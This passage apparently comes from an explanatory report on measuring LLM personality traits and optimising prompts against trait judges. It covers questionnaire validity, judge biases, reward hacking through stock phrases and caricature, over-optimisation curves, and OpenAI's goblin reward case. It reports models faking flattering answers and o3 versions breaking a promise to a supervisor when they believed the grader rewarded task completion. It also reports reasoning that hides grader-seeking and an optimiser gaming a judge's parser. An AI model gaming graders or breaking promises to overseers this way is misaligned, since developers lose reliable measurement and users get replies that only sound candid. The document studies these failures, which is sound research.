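In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues applied this kind of analysis to 18 models. Correlations need many respondents, and a model is only one, so the researchers varied the prompt. They combined 50 short biographies, such as one of someone who works in an animal shelter, with five wordings of the instructions and five of the answer scale. Under each of the 1,250 combinations, they gave every model a Big Five questionnaire of 300 statements, the shorter Big Five Inventory, and 11 tests of related qualities such as aggression and creativity. They put each statement in a separate prompt so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones.

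The table gives the average correlation between the two Big Five questionnaires for the same trait, and the gap between that average and the average size of the correlations for different traits. The researchers wanted a gap of at least 0.40. The middle column is the average for different traits, calculated by subtracting the gap from the same-trait average.

| Model | Same trait | Different traits | Gap |
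|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | 0.05 | 0.29 | −0.24 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

PaLM 62B was not trained to follow instructions, and its scores on the two questionnaires were almost unrelated, as were those of the other models without such training. Flan-PaLM 62B, the instruction-trained version, passed. Among instruction-trained models, larger ones generally did better. Scores also tended to relate to the other 11 tests as they do in people. For example, more agreeable profiles scored lower on aggression.

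Even for GPT-4o, however, scores on supposedly different traits correlated at about 0.42, whereas in people the Big Five are only weakly related. One possible cause is a halo effect, where the model may rate a person with a favourable biography as more sociable, more careful and calmer. The design can also show only that a model's answers change coherently when the biography changes, not that the model has a personality of its own.

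The researchers also saw a weakness in validating questionnaires with other questionnaires, so they had four models write social media posts from 2,250 prompts, each asking for one of nine levels of a Big Five trait. A separate program rated the personality expressed in the posts. Its ratings correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people.

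The comparison with people makes the models look better than they should. The prompts covered the full range from "extremely" low to "extremely" high, and a wide range makes any correlation larger. They also contained trait adjectives such as "anxious", so a model that simply follows instructions will agree with anxious statements and then write anxious posts. The result is still useful to someone who wants to steer by prompt, because the effect of a prompt can carry over from a questionnaire to free writing, as it did in the stories that *IROTE* used as a test.

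### Flattering answers

People often describe themselves as better than they are, a habit psychologists call socially desirable responding. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern in language models. The researchers gave each model a Big Five questionnaire of 100 statements and varied the number of statements per prompt. When GPT-4 received 20 statements per prompt instead of one, its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02 on a five-point scale, and its scores on the other four traits rose by 0.73 to 0.96. The average change was 1.20 times the standard deviation among people, a very large effect for a change in format.

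The likely explanation is that a longer list is easier to recognise as a personality test. Given five randomly chosen statements, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality survey more than 90 per cent of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking such a survey shifted its scores about as much as asking five questions together. A tendency to agree with everything can't explain the whole effect, because the shift shrank by only about half when the researchers negated all the statements so that agreeing lowered the trait score.

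Salecha and colleagues ran these experiments in 2023, but newer models are also easy to push in this direction. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tested nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. Each model played 50 invented people whose Big Five levels the researchers had set in advance. It answered the same 60 statements twice for each person, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to make the best possible impression. The researchers measured the effect on each trait as

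$$d_z = \frac{\text{mean shift}}{\text{standard deviation of the shifts}}$$

with the shifts taken across the 50 people. Nine models and five traits gave 45 comparisons. All 45 showed a statistically significant shift in the flattering direction.

The researchers then arranged the same 60 statements in 30 pairs. The two statements in a pair described different traits but were almost equally desirable, and the model had to indicate which one fitted better and by how much. It could therefore no longer agree strongly with every desirable statement. Only 4 of the 45 comparisons still showed a significant shift. But the scores matched the intended personalities less closely, although most models kept an average correlation of at least 0.50. The weaker match may be partly due to having 30 answers instead of 60.

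Since the models were following an instruction, the experiment measures how easily a questionnaire can be faked and provides little evidence of how much models overrate themselves by default. Ease of faking is the relevant measure for a prompt search. Candour is a desirable trait, so an optimiser rewarded by a candour questionnaire could raise the score with a prompt that amounts to "make a good impression". Pairing "I point out problems early" with "I support people through setbacks" would make this harder, because both sound admirable.

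### Self-reports and behaviour

To find out whether models behave as they describe themselves, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 instruction-trained models the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-control, and then tested their behaviour with tasks adapted from psychology:

- For risk-taking, the model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over in a game where good cards earned points and bad ones lost them.
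- For social bias, it matched names associated with different groups to positive or negative words.
- For honesty, it answered factual questions and gave its confidence twice, so the researchers could compare its confidence with its accuracy and with its own second estimate.
- For sycophancy, it answered a moral dilemma, then received the same dilemma with a user's opposing opinion. The measure was how often it switched sides.

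Research on people suggests how each trait should relate to each task; extraverts, for example, tend to take more risks. Only about 24 per cent of the associations between traits and tasks in the models were statistically significant, and 52 per cent of those went in the direction expected from people, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The larger models did somewhat better. Across all associations, GPT-4o matched the human direction in 68 per cent and Qwen3 235B in 82 per cent, but only Qwen's result was clearly above chance.

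This first experiment may understate the connection between a model's questionnaire scores and its behaviour. The researchers analysed each model separately, using 27 runs with different standard prompts, temperatures and random seeds. They also showed that instruction training makes a model's self-reports stable. If its scores barely change from run to run, there is little variation for its behaviour to correlate with.

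A second experiment created much larger differences. The researchers gave the models an agreeable or a self-controlled persona, each worded in three ways. All three versions of the agreeable persona strongly raised the models' self-reported agreeableness. But the models gave in to the user's opinion only slightly more often, if at all, and not consistently across versions. The self-controlled persona raised the models' scores on the self-control questionnaire but had no reliable effect on how they played the card game.

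These results count against using a questionnaire to predict behaviour. They are weaker evidence that persona prompts change nothing, since a kind and cooperative character has no obvious reason to abandon a moral position. Agreeable people may tend to do so, but a prompt listing agreeable adjectives needn't produce every tendency found in agreeable people. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

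Frising and Balcells found a similar limit when they steered Llama 3.3 70B through its internal activations. The model had to choose five statements that suited it from a list of ten, half of them typical of extraverts. Steering reliably changed which ones it chose, but had little influence on its answers to open questions. A developer who relied on the choice of statements would have overestimated the effect on users.

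### Observers and their stereotypes

Rating the replies themselves avoids some of these problems. Observers read the kind of text that users will receive, and the developer can choose questions where candour matters. No one has to assume that the model can describe itself accurately.

*Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality* (Molchanova, Mikhailova et al., 2025) compares an automatic classifier, GPT-4o, with human annotators. Four models answered questions about their preferences and outlook while playing someone with a given level of one Big Five trait. Eight annotators rated about 288 of the answers, with three annotators per answer, from −2 (low) to +2 (high), or marked the trait as impossible to judge. GPT-4o received the same instructions, along with a prompt to list clues in the text, then explain its reasoning, then give a score.

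In the table, human agreement is Fleiss' kappa for sorting the texts into four groups: low, middle, high and impossible to judge. The F1 score measures how well the classifier reproduced the annotators' groups. It combines the share of the classifier's labels that were correct with the share of texts in each group that the classifier found. A perfect score is 1. The last column is the average distance between the classifier's score and the annotators' average.

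| Trait | Human agreement | Classifier F1 | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.66 | 0.75 | 1.05 |
| Extraversion | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Agreeableness | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Neuroticism | 0.57 | 0.50 | 1.77 |

The average error of 1.77 for neuroticism is very large on this scale, since a classifier that answered 0 every time could never be wrong by more than 2. The texts partly explain the error. Nearly half of those meant to express neuroticism contained no detectable sign of it, and most models wrote calm answers even when the prompt asked for anxious ones. The annotators also agreed least on this trait. More surprisingly, the classifier usually put texts in the right group for conscientiousness, yet its scores were off by more than a point on average, which would be a serious fault in a reward.

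A classifier that measures openness well may still measure neuroticism badly, and it would need to be checked separately for candour.

Agreement with people is also limited evidence, because people and models may share stereotypes. Molchanova and colleagues asked the annotators to highlight the words that influenced them. Common ones were "curiosity" and "creativity" in texts written for high openness, and "responsibility" and "organization" for high conscientiousness. About 16 per cent of the language patterns in the texts came straight from the prompts that produced them. Someone who writes "I value organization" sounds conscientious to a person and to GPT-4o, but may still miss deadlines. Since the questions were about the writer's preferences and outlook, the observers were largely reading self-descriptions in prose.

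Stereotypes can also introduce content the developer didn't ask for. In the posts collected by Serapio-García and colleagues, a persona with extremely low openness expressed conservative political views. The researchers suggest that the training data may link certain characteristics to certain personalities. If a developer rewarded low openness to get an assistant that prefers familiar methods, both the judge and the human raters might count political opinions as success.

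The same doubt applies to the human check of the persona vectors judge, where annotators nearly always picked the reply that the judge had scored higher. This agreement shows that the judge's scores match people's sense of how a passionate reply sounds. For candour, the developer can add a measure that depends less on how a reply sounds, such as the number of planted flaws it identifies. If the judge's scores rise with this count across many replies, a shared stereotype is less likely to explain the scores.

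### What a model's personality is

Researchers disagree about what these tests measure. *The Personality Trap* (2026), a paper on the biases of generated personas, cites several studies that support personality tests for language models as valid and reliable, and three that argue against using self-report tests at all. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* includes the more radical objection that traits derived from people may not meaningfully apply to language models, which would then need their own theories.

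Han and colleagues are sceptical. They argue that human personality rests on motives, emotions and ways of thinking, whereas a model's traits probably come from matching surface patterns in language. They conclude that current training shapes what models output without giving them lasting dispositions. Their main evidence is that models' self-reports don't match their behaviour.

Lee and colleagues use a less demanding definition. They point out that psychologists have measured human personality as an enduring pattern of behaviour and language, without treating it as an inner mechanism. By this definition, a lasting pattern in a model's text can be a personality. Okada and colleagues are more cautious and read questionnaire scores only as tendencies to respond in certain ways to standard prompts.

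Part of the disagreement is about words, but one part can be tested. For Cronbach and Meehl, a construct implies predictions about how someone with the attribute will probably act in a given situation. The pattern has to hold in situations that the test didn't include, but it doesn't have to come from feelings or motives. The models in the study by Han and colleagues did badly on this requirement. Someone who thinks that models have no inner life can still test whether an assistant that is candid about business plans is also candid about medical symptoms.

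How much of this matters depends on what the developer wants. If the goal is a style, such as short sentences and no small talk, only the text matters. The developer can ignore the debate about personality, and needs only a fair sample of users' questions and a way to check the style in the replies. Even a stereotype may be good enough, since the purpose of a warm style is to make replies seem warm to most users.

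Candour requires more evidence, because users rely on it most when they don't know what the problem is and can't tell a candid reply from one that only sounds candid. A developer who calls the assistant candid is predicting that it will mention serious problems in conversations nobody has tested. Planting flaws in tax returns, recipes and travel plans would test that prediction more widely than asking twenty questions about business plans.

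## How can a prompt earn a high score without the trait?

The search uses only the total score $\bar{s}(Q) = t(Q) + b(Q) + \varepsilon$, so it cannot distinguish a rewrite that raises the evaluator's systematic error $b$ from one that raises the trait $t$. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the developer's current prompt averages 60 out of 100 for candour and the optimiser proposes two rewrites.

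| Prompt | Trait | Bias | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current prompt | 55 | 5 | 60 |
| H: adds "Find the weakest assumption in the user's plan and explain what happens if it fails." | 65 | 5 | 70 |
| J: adds "Open every reply with 'I'll be blunt'." | 55 | 20 | 75 |

Prompt H adds 10 points of candour to the score and prompt J adds 15 points of bias, so the search keeps J. If each average has a standard error of 3 points, J scores higher 88 per cent of the time. Collecting nine times as many replies cuts the error to 1 point and raises that figure to more than 99.9 per cent, so better sampling makes the search more likely to choose the wrong prompt.

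A bias that was the same for every prompt, such as a judge's general severity, would do no harm, but one that differs between prompts can outweigh a loss of the trait. For example, a version of J that made the assistant 4 points less candid would still score 71, which is higher than H's score.

It is often easier to write a prompt that exploits this kind of bias than one that makes the assistant candid. A prompt applies one instruction to every question, which suits an opening phrase because the phrase is the same every time. To be candid about twenty different plans, the assistant has to find twenty different problems.

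A check on ordinary replies can easily miss the flaw. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* gives a small numerical example, with a reward made of 60 per cent quality and 40 per cent an irrelevant feature:

| Output | How often the model writes it | Quality | Irrelevant feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
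| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows that the highest reward goes to the worst output, even though reward and quality correlate at 0.88 across the model's normal output. Most people validating a judge would be satisfied with that correlation. If one rewrite in fifty had a comparable flaw, a search through 200 independent rewrites would have a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one flawed rewrite.

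### Announcing the trait

Take a new test question. A user who has never run further than 5 kilometres plans to run a marathon in six weeks and asks for an opinion. The serious problem is the lack of time to train. Under prompt J, the assistant might reply:

> I'll be blunt: great plan! Get some decent shoes and enjoy the day.

The rubric for candour told the judge to ignore such announcements, but a judge may not follow that instruction perfectly.

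Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *P4*, documented the effect of announcing on four small models, with between 1.1 and 13 billion parameters. Their method looks for a string of about 20 tokens that makes a model answer in a given personality when it follows the user's question. It works as follows:

1. The researchers took answers that GPT-4 had written in the character of a neurotic, extraverted or agreeable person, to questions such as "What is your opinion of Atlanta?"
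2. They put a self-description such as "As a neurotic person" at the start of the target answers, because the search struggled without one.
3. The search began with 20 exclamation marks and replaced tokens one at a time for 1,000 steps, using gradients to find replacements that made the target answers more likely.
4. A classifier then labelled the personality in the model's new replies.

The finished strings are mostly gibberish, with fragments such as "inner persona" and "ged insp elaborate". The classifier measured the results but played no part in the search, so P4 isn't a case of an optimiser learning to fool a classifier. The researchers also ran a more useful comparison, in which they simply told the models to open with the self-description. The figures below are averages over four models and three traits. Accuracy is the share of replies in which the classifier found the requested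 trait.

| Prompt | Classifier accuracy | GPT-4 rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the personality | 0.351 | 3.6 |
| Asks for the opening phrase | 0.541 | 4.0 |
| P4 string | 0.779 | 4.2 |

The rise from 0.351 to 0.541 has two possible explanations. The phrase may earn a high score from the classifier whatever follows it. One of the paper's examples opens "As an extraversion person" and then expresses "a deep appreciation for the vibrant and diverse city of Atlanta", which is generic praise that isn't specific to extraverts. Or the phrase may make the rest of the reply more extraverted, because the model has just described itself that way. Zhang and colleagues chose their target answers with this second effect in mind.

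The results partly support both readings. With Llama 2 7B and extraversion, accuracy rose from 0.24 to 0.50 with the phrase and to 0.80 with P4, while GPT-4's rating hardly moved (4.77, 4.76 and 4.83). That looks like a classifier reacting to a label, although a rating of 4.77 out of 5 had little room to rise. With Vicuna 7B and neuroticism, accuracy rose from 0.12 to 0.69 to 0.97, and GPT-4's rating rose too, from 2.75 to 3.89 to 4.20. That looks more like a real change in the replies, but the text GPT-4 rated also included the opening phrase, which may have raised its ratings as well.

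Trait names were among the most frequent of the personality-related words that became more likely under the P4 strings, which fits the first reading. But the phrase doesn't work every time, since it lowered accuracy in 3 of the 12 combinations of model and trait. Two of those three were on TinyLlama, the smallest model, which may have failed to follow the instruction.

Scoring each reply without its opening phrase would separate the two readings, but the paper doesn't report this. If "I'll be blunt" leads the assistant to mention the lack of training time, prompt J is a good prompt and part of its 15 points reflects the trait. If the assistant still writes "great plan", all 15 points are bias.

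Even then, such tricks were less necessary for capable models. GPT-4 scored 0.873 when the researchers simply asked for the personality and 0.776 when they used a string found on Llama 2 7B.

### Stock markers of style

A reply can also sound candid without announcing it:

> Bottom line: pacing is your biggest risk. Hard truth: nobody can run it for you. Next step: buy some energy gels.

Each sentence is phrased as frank advice, and the reply names a "biggest risk", as draft B required, but it never mentions the six weeks. A judge that checks only whether the reply names a risk would give it full marks. To check whether the reply names the right risk, a judge would first have to identify that risk itself.

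*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reports a production case in which a prompt search found a shortcut of this type. The system reviewed documents for defects and explained its reasons, and a language-model judge assessed whether those reasons matched reference explanations. One rewritten prompt raised the pass rate for reasons from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent by copying vocabulary that the judge scored highly, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. The case is close to the developer's situation because the search changed only a prompt and a separate measure was available to compare with the judge's score. But it is a single case from one practitioner, and it did not involve a trait.

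This can happen even if the judge has no fixed list of favourite words. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, observed judges of code giving too much credit for tidy structure and descriptive comments, and too little weight to faults that would appear only when the program ran. More generally, LLM judges can be swayed by text that is irrelevant to the quality they are meant to score. OpenAI's "Nerdy" reward also favoured a marker of style, in its case goblin metaphors.

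### Caricature

The next reply does contain some candour:

> Six weeks is nowhere near enough, and you'll get hurt. You also plan badly, you picked the wrong race, and your message has two typos.

The first sentence is what a candid adviser should say, and it earns a 5 under the rubric. The second adds nothing the user needs. The reply keeps its 5 because the judge must ignore insults under the rubric, but a judge with a looser instruction might prefer the reply to a plain warning.

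Caricature does more damage when the user's plan is sound. The rubric penalizes unsupported praise but not unsupported criticism. A prompt that tells the assistant to name a serious problem in every reply will score well on the flawed plans in the test, but it will also make the assistant invent problems for a runner who has trained for a year. If every test question contained a real flaw, the developer wouldn't notice this behavior.

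*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) discusses a similar effect with the length of answers. In the examples used to train an evaluator, longer answers may always be better, so the evaluator learns to reward length. Optimisation then produces answers much longer than any in those examples, where extra length no longer helps. Researchers call this extremal Goodhart, because the measure fails only at the extreme. The same could easily happen with criticism. Most assistants criticise too little, so among ordinary replies more criticism usually means more candour. An evaluator that has learned this pattern will keep rewarding criticism even when more of it no longer means more candour.

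### Fitting the test questions

Suppose that most of the developer's twenty questions concern small businesses. After several rounds, the optimiser adds this instruction: "Check the sales forecast, and work out how many months of rent the user's savings would cover." The replies about cafés and shops become more candid, and the judge is right to score them higher. The runner receives this:

> The entry fee is small compared with your savings, so the financial risk is low. Go ahead!

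The high score is correct for the questions asked, because the assistant is candid about business plans. But the developer wanted an assistant that is candid in general. Repeating the measurement won't reveal the problem, and neither will new questions if they also concern small businesses. Gao and colleagues describe overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy is the score on a limited sample and the real aim is to do well outside that sample.

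A search can also exploit the program that processes the judge's replies. In an early prototype of Wahi's system, an optimiser rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its ratings of computer code closer to reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned prose without any ratings, and the program filled in a 3 for every missing number. Since a constant 3 was closer to the reference ratings than the judge's own scores, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the program selected the placeholder as the best prompt. If the candour judge's program also gave a 3 to any reply it couldn't read, a prompt that often led to unreadable replies from the judge could beat one that earned genuine scores of 2.

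### Over-optimisation

So far the trait has mostly stayed level while the score rose, but it can also rise at first and then fall. Gao and colleagues studied this pattern. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a large reward model, a model trained to predict which replies people prefer, and called its score the gold reward. They then trained smaller reward models on its judgments as proxies. When they optimised a language model against one of these proxies, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold reward rose to a peak and then fell.

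One of their two methods of optimisation was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ replies to a question and the proxy picks the best. A larger $n$ means stronger optimisation. The researchers measured its strength by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the selected replies differ statistically from the model's usual ones:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

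With $d$ as the square root of this number, the gold reward followed the formula

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $R = 0$ is the unoptimised model. The constant $\alpha$ describes how fast optimisation helps at first, and $\beta$ describes how fast the growing error of the proxy eats into that benefit. The peak lies at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$. Take invented values of $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.2$. The peak is then at $d = 2$, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 4 and about 148 replies per question:

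| Replies per question ($n$) | $d$ | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

Choosing from 60,000 replies gives a worse result than choosing from ten, even though the proxy score is much higher. The researchers proposed the formula after seeing data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it still held when they tested it with up to 60,000 replies. For reinforcement learning, their other method, they found a slightly different formula, $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$.

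Larger proxies and more training data reduced the problem. A larger language model did not make it worse, as the gold reward peaked at nearly the same distance for models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferred replies without a separate reward model.

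*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and up to 8,192 replies per question. With proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the peak gold reward grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 raises that term by only about 40 per cent, so a developer who trains an evaluator gets diminishing returns from labelling more data. The strength of optimisation that an evaluator can withstand also grows only with the logarithm of $M$.

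### Does the same curve apply to prompts?

These formulas come from sampling and from training weights, not from prompt search, so the developer can't use them to calculate how many rounds are safe. One reason is that the length of an edit doesn't tell us how much the replies will change, since a single added line can change them more than a page of additions. Gao and colleagues also warn against using KL divergence to compare different methods of optimisation, because reinforcement learning reached a much larger divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same benefit.

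The evidence on prompts covers only parts of the pattern. Hu and Tang measured false gains in prompt loops, but those gains came from luck on small sets of examples. In the document-review case, a score rose while true performance stayed level. Wahi says this isn't a full curve, because nobody tracked both measures as the optimisation grew stronger.

A prompt can only bring out behaviour that the model's existing weights allow, which might seem to limit how badly a prompt search can go wrong. Wahi examined this idea by calculating the effects of different methods on an imaginary model with five possible outputs. One method stood in for prompting and could shift the outputs' probabilities only in a restricted way. The model's average true quality started at 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

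When the evaluator overrated two rare, poor outputs, best-of-n sampling first raised true quality to about 0.68 and then lowered it towards 0.10. The prompt-like method ended with a true quality of 0.60, because it couldn't concentrate entirely on the worst of the overrated outputs. When the evaluator instead overrated the most common output, which was worthless, the prompt-like method ended with a true quality of 0.04 and a score of 0.87.

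This calculation uses an invented example, and real prompts needn't behave like the restricted method. But it shows that the right question to ask about a candour judge is whether the assistant easily produces the behaviour that the judge overrates. Any current assistant will open with "I'll be blunt" if a prompt asks for it, so limited reach doesn't protect against prompt J.

### Models that respond to the grader

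In all of these cases, the target model could have no information about the evaluator. But a model may also have learned to think about graders. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. This differs from gaming, because a model can skip difficult tests out of habit without any notion of a grader, and a reward-seeking model can behave well as long as the grader rewards good behaviour.

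That second possibility makes reward-seeking hard to detect, because a model that wants to please the grader and a model that wants to do what its developers intend will usually act alike. To tell them apart, the researchers gave two copies of the same model different beliefs by fine-tuning them on invented articles and other documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then took a coding test in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, although the task was impossible without it.

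The researchers applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points during a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

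When the late version believed that the grader rewarded completion, it broke its promise about as often as it had before reading any documents. Almost all of the reduction in broken promises came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. Both sets of documents made the early version break its promise less often, possibly because they all drew attention to honesty, so part of that reduction has nothing to do with the grader.

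A broader comparison used choices with no moral content, such as whether to write a loop or a more compact expression in a program. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the study, define a "grader gap" for a feature $f$:

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

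The gap is how often the model uses the feature when it believes the grader wants it and the developer doesn't, minus how often it does so when the two preferences are swapped. A model that ignores both preferences gets a gap of zero, and one that always follows the grader gets 100 percentage points. The average gap over 14 coding tests trended upwards during o3's training, more strongly in some tests than in others. When the documents set users against developers and left the grader out, the gap stayed comparatively flat. In gpt-oss-120b, an open-weights model, the average gap was 33 points, and it was 86 points in a version that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests.

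The o3 results show that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to a grader's preferences, but they come from unfinished versions of one model without safety training, so they don't show how a released assistant behaves. Prompt refinement can't create this sensitivity because it doesn't change the weights, but it could find prompts that exploit it if the target model already has it. For instance, an optimiser might write, "An expert panel will score your reply for candour." That could lead the target model to tailor its reply to whatever such a panel would reward.

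Stating the grader's preference in the prompt might backfire, because some models treat such a statement as a test. GPT-5.5 recognised one of these set-ups and wrote code in the style that the user preferred. Partly for this reason, the researchers changed the models' beliefs through training instead. A model's reasoning also doesn't reliably show whether it is trying to satisfy the grader. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of their transcripts but acted to satisfy it in 39 to 42 per cent.

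If the sentence about the expert panel raised the score, the developer would ship it with the rest of the prompt, and its effect might well last. But the assistant would be guessing what experts look for in a candid reply. The runner could get a line that only sounds candid, such as "Hard truth: nobody can run it for you," or a clear warning about the six weeks.

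## How does the rewarded trait drift from what its name meant?

A reward can keep a trait's name for months while the behaviour it encourages changes. The best-documented case is OpenAI's goblin problem, because the company traced a habit users had noticed to a single reward.

### OpenAI's goblins

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. The company searched ChatGPT's replies for verbal tics, and included "goblin" and "gremlin" at the request of a safety researcher who had seen each word a few times. Use of "goblin" had risen 175 per cent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" 52 per cent, which didn't look alarming at the time. Both words became more common again with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at which replies contained them.

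The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent per response under Nerdy as elsewhere. The Nerdy system prompt explains some of this, since it specified an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" mentor who undercuts pretension with playful language. But the part OpenAI published doesn't mention creatures.

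OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to check how the training rewards had scored replies that the model wrote during reinforcement learning. Codex compared replies containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with replies to the same task that contained neither word. Keeping the task the same matters because replies to a question about fantasy games will tend both to mention goblins and to be playful, so a comparison across all tasks could link the words to high scores even if the reward didn't favour them within any one task. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the replies with creature words higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets.

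A simplified model of training shows why a small preference is enough to spread a word. Let $p$ be the share of replies that contain the word. Suppose that each training step multiplies the probability of a reply by $e^{\eta r}$, where $r$ is its reward and $\eta$ is a small step size, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The share changes by about

$$p_{\text{new}} - p \approx \eta \, p(1-p)\,(\bar{r}_{\text{with}} - \bar{r}_{\text{without}})$$

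The last bracket is the difference in average reward between replies with and without the word, which OpenAI examined in its audit. While the word is rare, its share grows by roughly the same percentage at every step. At 10 per cent per step, a word that starts in 1 of 10,000 replies reaches about 1 in 100 after 48 steps, and hardly anyone would notice it for most of that time. Real training algorithms follow this model only loosely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

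Under the formula, the word "goblin" can spread even if the reward doesn't favour the word itself, as long as playful replies score higher and happen to contain it more often. OpenAI's audit can't show whether the reward favoured the word or only the playful replies it appeared in. Testing this would require pairs of replies that differ only in that word.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet the habit also appeared without it. OpenAI found that mentions rose by nearly the same relative proportion in both settings over training. To illustrate with invented numbers, they might rise from 2 to 6 per cent of replies with the prompt and from 0.02 to 0.06 per cent without it. OpenAI's explanation includes a feedback loop. Some of the rewarded replies contain the tic, so the model produces it more often during training. Developers then reuse some of those replies for supervised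 fine-tuning, which makes the model even more likely to produce the tic. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. The search shows that the loop could operate, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how much of the rise came from it.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of the training data. Mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell once the personality was gone. GPT-5.5 had already started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did even though it never launched with a Nerdy option. For Codex, OpenAI added a prompt instruction that suppresses these words but leaves the tendency in GPT-5.5's weights. It also published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the creatures back.

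OpenAI doesn't say whether the reward came from a language-model judge with a rubric, a trained reward model or something else, so other developers can't tell which kind of evaluator to be wary of. It also doesn't give the number of datasets or the size of the preference. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2 per cent is 21, with 16 showing the preference. If each dataset were independent and equally likely to show the preference or not, 16 or more out of 21 would show it about 1.3 per cent of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, though somewhat more likely than this calculation suggests, because OpenAI picked out this reward for looking unusual.

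### What carries over to prompts

A prompt search can also end up selecting for a marker instead of the trait. For example, the candour judge could come to favour answers that contain "hard truth", as the Nerdy reward favoured answers that mentioned goblins. The developer can check for this with the kind of audit OpenAI ran, because the search tests every prompt on the same twenty questions.

A phrase spreads to other settings only if it is trained into the model's weights, because a phrase that comes from a prompt disappears with the prompt. A prompt search doesn't reuse the model's outputs by default, but a developer can reuse them by pasting high-scoring replies into the prompt as examples or by fine-tuning the next model on a year of saved replies.

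Sources disagree about how far a rewarded habit spreads, even when training changes the model's weights. Anthropic's persona selection model treats the assistant as one of many characters that a language model can simulate. If training changes that character, the change should show wherever the character appears. *RL creates split personas* accepts that this describes part of post-training, but argues that enough reinforcement learning teaches a model to adopt, in each context, whichever persona is likeliest to earn the reward there. The essay presents no new experiments. The goblin case partly fits each view. The word stayed far more common under the Nerdy prompt, as the split-persona view would predict, but that view doesn't easily explain why its use rose in parallel elsewhere.

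### Warmth and accuracy

Goblins are easy to spot and do little harm, but rewarding a trait can also encourage behaviour that matters more and that the trait's score doesn't measure.

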